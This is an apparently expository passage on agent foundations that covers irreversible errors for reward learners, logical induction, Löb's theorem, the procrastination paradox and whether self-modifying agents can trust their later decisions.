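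A similar argument applies to a BRIA. Suppose each day it can take the sure reward of 0.6 or pull a lever, which gives 1 the first time but makes every later reward 0. If the agent never pulls the lever, it gets at most 0.6 a day, so its estimate must be below 1 on infinitely many days. On those days it rejects a hypothesis that recommends the lever and promises 1. Rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it violates the coverage requirement. Every BRIA that considers the hypothesis must therefore eventually pull the lever, and its long-run average reward is then 0 instead of 0.6. It still meets the criterion and keeps its guarantee about sure rewards, because the sure option now gives 0.

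Discounting doesn't solve the problem of the lever either. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that pulls it on day 1 gets a discounted average of 0.1 instead of 0.6. A single mistake normally doesn't affect the long-run average, but only because each day's choice leaves later payoffs unchanged.

Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who takes over when it would otherwise explore. In the limit, their agent does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. An isolated agent has no mentor, but unlike theirs, it can examine the lever in its world's program and try to prove what the lever does without touching it. If the 0.6 is safe, the agent can keep taking it until it finds a proof. There is no general bound on how long this takes, and if there is no safe option, the agent also has to decide when to stop thinking.

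### Which guarantees survive

An agent that chooses its policy in advance is limited by the prices it uses, which come from an earlier market. In the running example, if the agent uses prices from day 1,000 on day 1,000,000, it relies on a market that had settled only 28 digits. It can at least compare whole courses of action, including ones that begin with pulling the lever, but no guarantee applies to the prices it uses to compare them.

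Treating computations as experiments gives the strongest guarantees at finite times. A bounded-optimal program has the best average result over a given set of worlds from the start, and that average counts the harm from every delay and permanent mistake. An agent that estimates answers by practising on examples can generate new examples whenever it likes, so it doesn't have to wait for the results of its real bets.

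| Position | When results arrive ever later | Speed of learning | One irreversible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on theorems | Eisenstat's prior still converges on each sentence | No computable bound, but some weak limits on its probabilities hold from the start | Protection depends on the prior |
| Logical induction | The price of a pseudorandom digit still approaches the right value | No computable bound | No protection |
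| Learning from reward | Only the guarantee about payoffs the agent can compute at once survives | Computable but very slow for hypotheses that keep their promises | The criterion can force the error |
| Choosing a policy in advance | Depends on the earlier prices | Slower than the market itself | Can compare whole plans, but only with early prices |
| Computations as experiments | Practice examples replace late results | The best average result from the first day | Counts at full cost in the average |

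The last row requires someone to choose the set of worlds or the distribution of questions and find the best program for it. The results are good on average over that set, but may be bad in the agent's actual world. Logical induction and BRIAs don't require this choice, but they guarantee nothing about the agent's first decisions.

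## Whether the agent can rely on its later decisions

An agent with endless time can always postpone actions, so the value of what it does today depends on what it will do later. For example, if there is a prize for answering one hard question, another day of thinking is worthwhile only if the agent will eventually answer. The agent can reason about its later self as it would about any other part of the world. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) take this approach to agents that can rewrite themselves in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, and they treat leaving the program unchanged as one way of choosing a successor. So even an agent that never rewrites itself has to judge whether tomorrow's version will choose well.

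### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent takes an action only after proving, in some theory T such as Peano arithmetic, that the action is good enough, and will follow the same rule tomorrow. To rely on tomorrow's choice without checking it, the agent needs to know that whatever T proves about actions is true. T must therefore prove □A → A for every claim A about actions, where □A means "T proves A".

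The formula □A → A means that if T proves A, then A is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this formula only if T also proves A. When A is the false claim 0 = 1, the formula means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can prove this only if T is inconsistent.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions that lead to Löb's theorem in any system that can form sentences about themselves:

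- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that □A implies □□A.
- T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.

Now suppose T proves □A → A, and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then A". The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L.
2. L says that A follows from this, so T proves A.
3. By the assumption □A → A, it follows that A is true.
4. So if T proves L, then A is true. This is exactly what L says, and T can carry out the whole argument, so T proves L.
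5. T therefore proves □L, and from L and □L it proves A.

This holds for any statement A, so if Fallenstein and Soares's agent trusted all of T's proofs, it could prove that every possible action is at least as good as its default.

Common logics of knowledge and belief also meet the three conditions, so *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* concludes that they become inconsistent once they allow self-reference. The paper presents two logics that avoid this inconsistency, but they don't remove the problem for an agent that acts on proofs in arithmetic, because provability in Peano arithmetic and its usual extensions meets the three conditions.

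### Trusting someone else's proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem causes trouble for agents that may act only after a proof. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory T. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine learns that T proves A but can't conclude from this that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The machine also can't accept A if it can show that a proof exists but the proof is too long to write out.

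If the machine may act once it proves A, one could also let it act once it proves "T proves A". Weaver shows that this isn't enough. The machine may prove "A is true or T proves A" without being able to prove either half. It may also prove that, for every n, T proves A(n), but be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. For example, T can prove that it has a proof of each case of its own consistency, but not that all the cases hold.

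### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent full trust in its own proofs leads to a worse problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants to press a button at least once and doesn't care when. Its payoff is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. It presses by default and waits only if it has a proof in T that waiting is at least as good. Suppose T includes the principle that whatever T proves is true. On day 1, the agent can argue as follows:

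1. Tomorrow it will run the same program in the same situation, and will either press or wait.
2. If it presses tomorrow, the payoff is 1.
3. If it waits tomorrow, it will have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Whatever T proves is true, so the payoff is again 1.
4. Waiting today therefore gives a payoff of 1, the same as pressing today.

The agent now has its proof, so it waits. On day 2 it is in the same situation, finds the same proof and waits again. It never presses, and its payoff is 0.

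The error is in step 3. Each day's proof relies on the next day's proof being correct, and this chain never reaches a day on which the agent presses. The agent isn't waiting to learn anything, unlike one that never acts because it loses nothing by thinking longer.

A theory that fully trusts itself is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, so we should expect that it can prove a false conclusion. But Fallenstein and Soares note that the informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning. Different versions of the argument have exposed problems in two separate attempts to get around Löb's theorem.

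### What it costs to avoid the paradox

The paradox depends on the agent fully trusting itself, having no deadline, and valuing its goal equally however late it is achieved. Dropping any one of these conditions can block the argument, but doing so has drawbacks in each case.

Without self-trust, step 3 fails. If T is standard set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, the agent can't justify waiting, so it presses on day 1. But it also can't justify harmless changes to itself, such as switching to a faster program that acts on proofs in the same theory. It can't prove that the new program will choose well, because it can't prove that the theory's theorems are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

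A compromise is to use a series of theories. Let T₀ be set theory, let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆. In the button example, it would wait seven days, reach T₀ and press on the eighth. It could justify only seven rewrites, which is too few for an endless process. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the general result that an agent can prove its successor's theory is consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own.

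Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory proves that the next one proves no false claims of a certain kind. These are claims that a condition holds at every time t, where a program can check each case, such as "the agent has caused no disaster by time t". An agent that uses this sequence can justify rewriting itself any number of times. The guarantee doesn't cover "the agent presses the button on some day", because no check at a finite time can refute that claim.

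A deadline lets the agent predict its later decisions without trusting proofs in general. If it must press the button by day 100, it can calculate on that day that waiting would yield no reward. On day 99, it can work through its own program to predict that it will press the next day. However, it may still wait until the last day, which leaves it only one attempt if the button might jam. Someone also has to choose the deadline, and many goals in an endless process don't have a natural one.

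Discounting gives the agent a reason not to delay. With a factor of 0.9, pressing tomorrow is worth only 0.9 times as much as pressing today, so the agent presses at once. But discounting also makes the agent rush when it would do better to wait. If nine days of preparation would double the payoff, waiting would be worth only about 0.77 times as much as pressing now, and the agent would press unprepared. Neither discounting nor a deadline helps an agent whose theory fully trusts itself, because such a theory is inconsistent and can prove that waiting is fine in every case.

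Another option is to let the agent wait only if it can prove that waiting is strictly better. This solves the button problem, because waiting is at best equally good. But the same rule causes problems for Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Such a machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that an inconsistency will later lead it, through a meaningless proof, to adopt the best possible policy by accident. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

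Weaver proposes that the machine act on claims it can prove to be assertible, which roughly means that they have a perfect justification. He constructs a theory that proves all its own theorems assertible. The theory avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule that assertible claims are true. If the machine proves "A is true or this theory proves A", it can conclude that A is assertible and act.

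Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves a false claim of arithmetic assertible. This seems to prevent endless procrastination. Since the agent is a program, "the agent presses the button on some day" is a claim of arithmetic. If the agent never pressed the button, the claim would be false, so the agent could never have proved it assertible. An agent that waits only when it has such a proof must therefore press eventually. However, if the agent knows that its successor will prove A assertible, it can conclude only that it is assertible that A is assertible. Each further successor adds another layer, so the agent still can't treat a successor's conclusions as its own.

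*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects to the proof-based approach because proofs about an environment depend on assumed prior probabilities and so are no more reliable than statistics. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about a later program's code. The objection is weaker still for an isolated agent, because its world is also a program.

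### Trusting later beliefs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically prevent procrastination. According to Fallenstein and Soares, an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

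Logical inductors do come to trust their later beliefs in a precise sense. Let φₙ be a sentence that an efficient program can write down for day n, let f(n) be a later day, and let p be a probability such as 0.9. Let Sₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most p, and let it rise smoothly to 1 as that price goes slightly above p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Eₙ(φₙ × Sₙ) ≥ p × Eₙ(Sₙ) − εₙ, where εₙ → 0.

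Here φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Roughly, the market's current probability for φₙ is at least p, conditional on its later price for φₙ being above p.

For example, suppose that on day 1,000 the market assigns probability 0.25 to the claim that its day-2,000 price for φ will be above 0.9. It should then assign at least 0.225 to the combined claim that φ is true and the later price is above 0.9. If the combined claim costs only 0.2, a trader could buy one share in it and sell 0.9 shares in "the later price is above 0.9" for 0.225, for an immediate gain of 0.025. If the later price turns out to be 0.9 or lower, both claims are false and the trader keeps the money. If it is higher, the trader owes 0.9 but can sell a share in φ for more than that. A trader could therefore exploit a market that repeatedly underpriced such combined claims.

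The smooth threshold matters because some sentences refer to their own later prices. Let φₙ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is below 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, φₙ is false, so a market given this information should assign φₙ a probability near 0, not 0.5. The theorem would therefore be false with a sharp threshold. The smooth version lets the market rely on its later prices in general, while allowing for sentences like φₙ, which are constructed to make those prices wrong.

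### Why trust in beliefs is not trust in actions

The theorem guarantees that the agent's later beliefs are good by its present standards, but not that the agent will use them well. In the 5-and-10 problem, a logical inductor can correctly predict that the agent will take 5 tomorrow, even though taking 10 would be better. The theorem still holds, because the mistake is about the value of taking 10, which the agent never does.

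An agent that relies on a logical inductor's prices can't put off pressing the button forever if the market correctly gives pressing an expected payoff of 1, although it may wait for any length of time. Let B be the sentence "the agent presses the button on some day", and suppose the agent never presses. Then B is false, so a sound theory doesn't prove it, and the inductor's price for B settles below 1. Waiting must then eventually look worse than pressing, so the agent presses, which contradicts the assumption. But if the market undervalues pressing, as it can undervalue taking 10, the agent may never press. An agent that ignores differences below 0.01 could also wait forever, if the theory can't refute B and B's price settles at 0.995.

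Mistrust of its later actions can also change what the agent should do today. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed draft, gives an example with two choices. Going north today yields 0.9 if the agent turns left tomorrow and 0.2 if it turns right, while going south yields 0.8 or 0.1 respectively. North is better by 0.1 whichever way the agent turns tomorrow. But if it expects to turn right after going north and left after going south, north is worth 0.2 and south 0.8.

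A 2018 result shows that logical inductors can have a limited kind of trust in their own future actions. Each day the agent chooses between two actions, and a known formula gives the payoff for any infinite sequence of actions. The agent takes the action with the higher expected payoff, assuming that its own program will choose all later actions. For any fixed number of days c, it comes to expect its choices over the next c days to do at least as well as any list of actions that an efficient program can produce.

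The proof has to assume that the agent expects to get the value of its best action, even if someone had changed its last c actions. The list of c actions can't depend on future prices, so the result doesn't cover rules such as "bet if the price is above 0.6". The number of days can't grow without limit, because the proof extends trust one day at a time and small errors add up. An error of 0.01 per day could amount to 1 over 100 days. The agent's first actions must also determine the payoff more and more closely as the days pass. The button problem without a deadline fails this condition, because the payoff could still be 0 or 1 after any number of days of waiting.

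### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting its later self if, given a stated set of possible changes, it doesn't prefer to make any of them. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties aren't motivated to change them over time.

It is easy to prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once gains nothing by rewriting itself, if its payoff depends only on how it behaves. For any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same behavior without one and earns just as much. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation and no stage of it has to trust another. They want results that meet what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.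 Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, study this kind of reasoning for successors far more intelligent than the agent. An isolated agent also needs such reasoning, because its later choices will depend on calculations it can't do yet.

An agent that makes each choice separately may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, the expected value of choosing red is $4 and that of choosing green is $2. It may therefore choose red both times, although it would get more by choosing green both times.

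For their strongest theorem, Demski and colleagues assume that such failures don't occur and that each rewrite changes only one other choice. The agent knows its decision rule but not which action the rule will select, yet it must value that action at least as highly as it would if it knew which action it was. They compare this requirement to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

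Demski and colleagues want a policy to specify what the agent will do for each possible set of beliefs, but logical induction doesn't yet support this. A sentence that lists all the market's prices on a given day is far longer than any sentence the market has priced by then. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend the prices to longer sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this extension, along with some further conditions, would lead to a better theorem.

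*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace the assumption about chess-like foresight with learning. It combines a logical inductor with a BRIA and argues that an agent's average apparent gain from rewriting itself goes to zero. Even if the proof is correct, the average can go to zero despite infinitely many exceptions, and an isolated agent doesn't see the rewards a BRIA learns from. A further problem, which Demski and colleagues point out, is that an agent can't learn how good permanent rewrites are, because at any finite time it hasn't yet seen all their consequences.

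In a 2025 theory of embedded Bayesian agents, an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Such an agent can learn from its record that it tends to put things off, but this doesn't always help. Suppose it starts by considering every daily probability of pressing equally likely. After 99 days of waiting, it gives itself only a 1 in 101 chance of pressing the next day. Yet it is still 99% sure that it will press within the next 9,900 days, and certain that it will press eventually. If it had given even a small probability to never pressing, it would have pressed on day 1, since it loses nothing by pressing. The agents in the 2025 theory also receive observations, which can correct their beliefs about the world. An isolated agent could learn only from its past actions and its own computations, and its program already determines both.

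### What would count as a solution

A solution would be a theorem about an agent that receives no new observations. The theorem would have to show that, from some day on, the agent expects its later choices to do at least as well as any alternative it could describe, including rules that use results it hasn't computed yet. It would also have to cover plans of any length, without assuming that the agent judges its later choices correctly.

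The agent's trust in its later decisions would also have to be justified. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox. This suggests testing whether the same agent both accepts a harmless rewrite of its program and presses the button, preferably by a day that someone can calculate in advance. Fallenstein and Soares considered the problem open in 2014, and Demski and colleagues describe their 2025 results as mathematical sketches.
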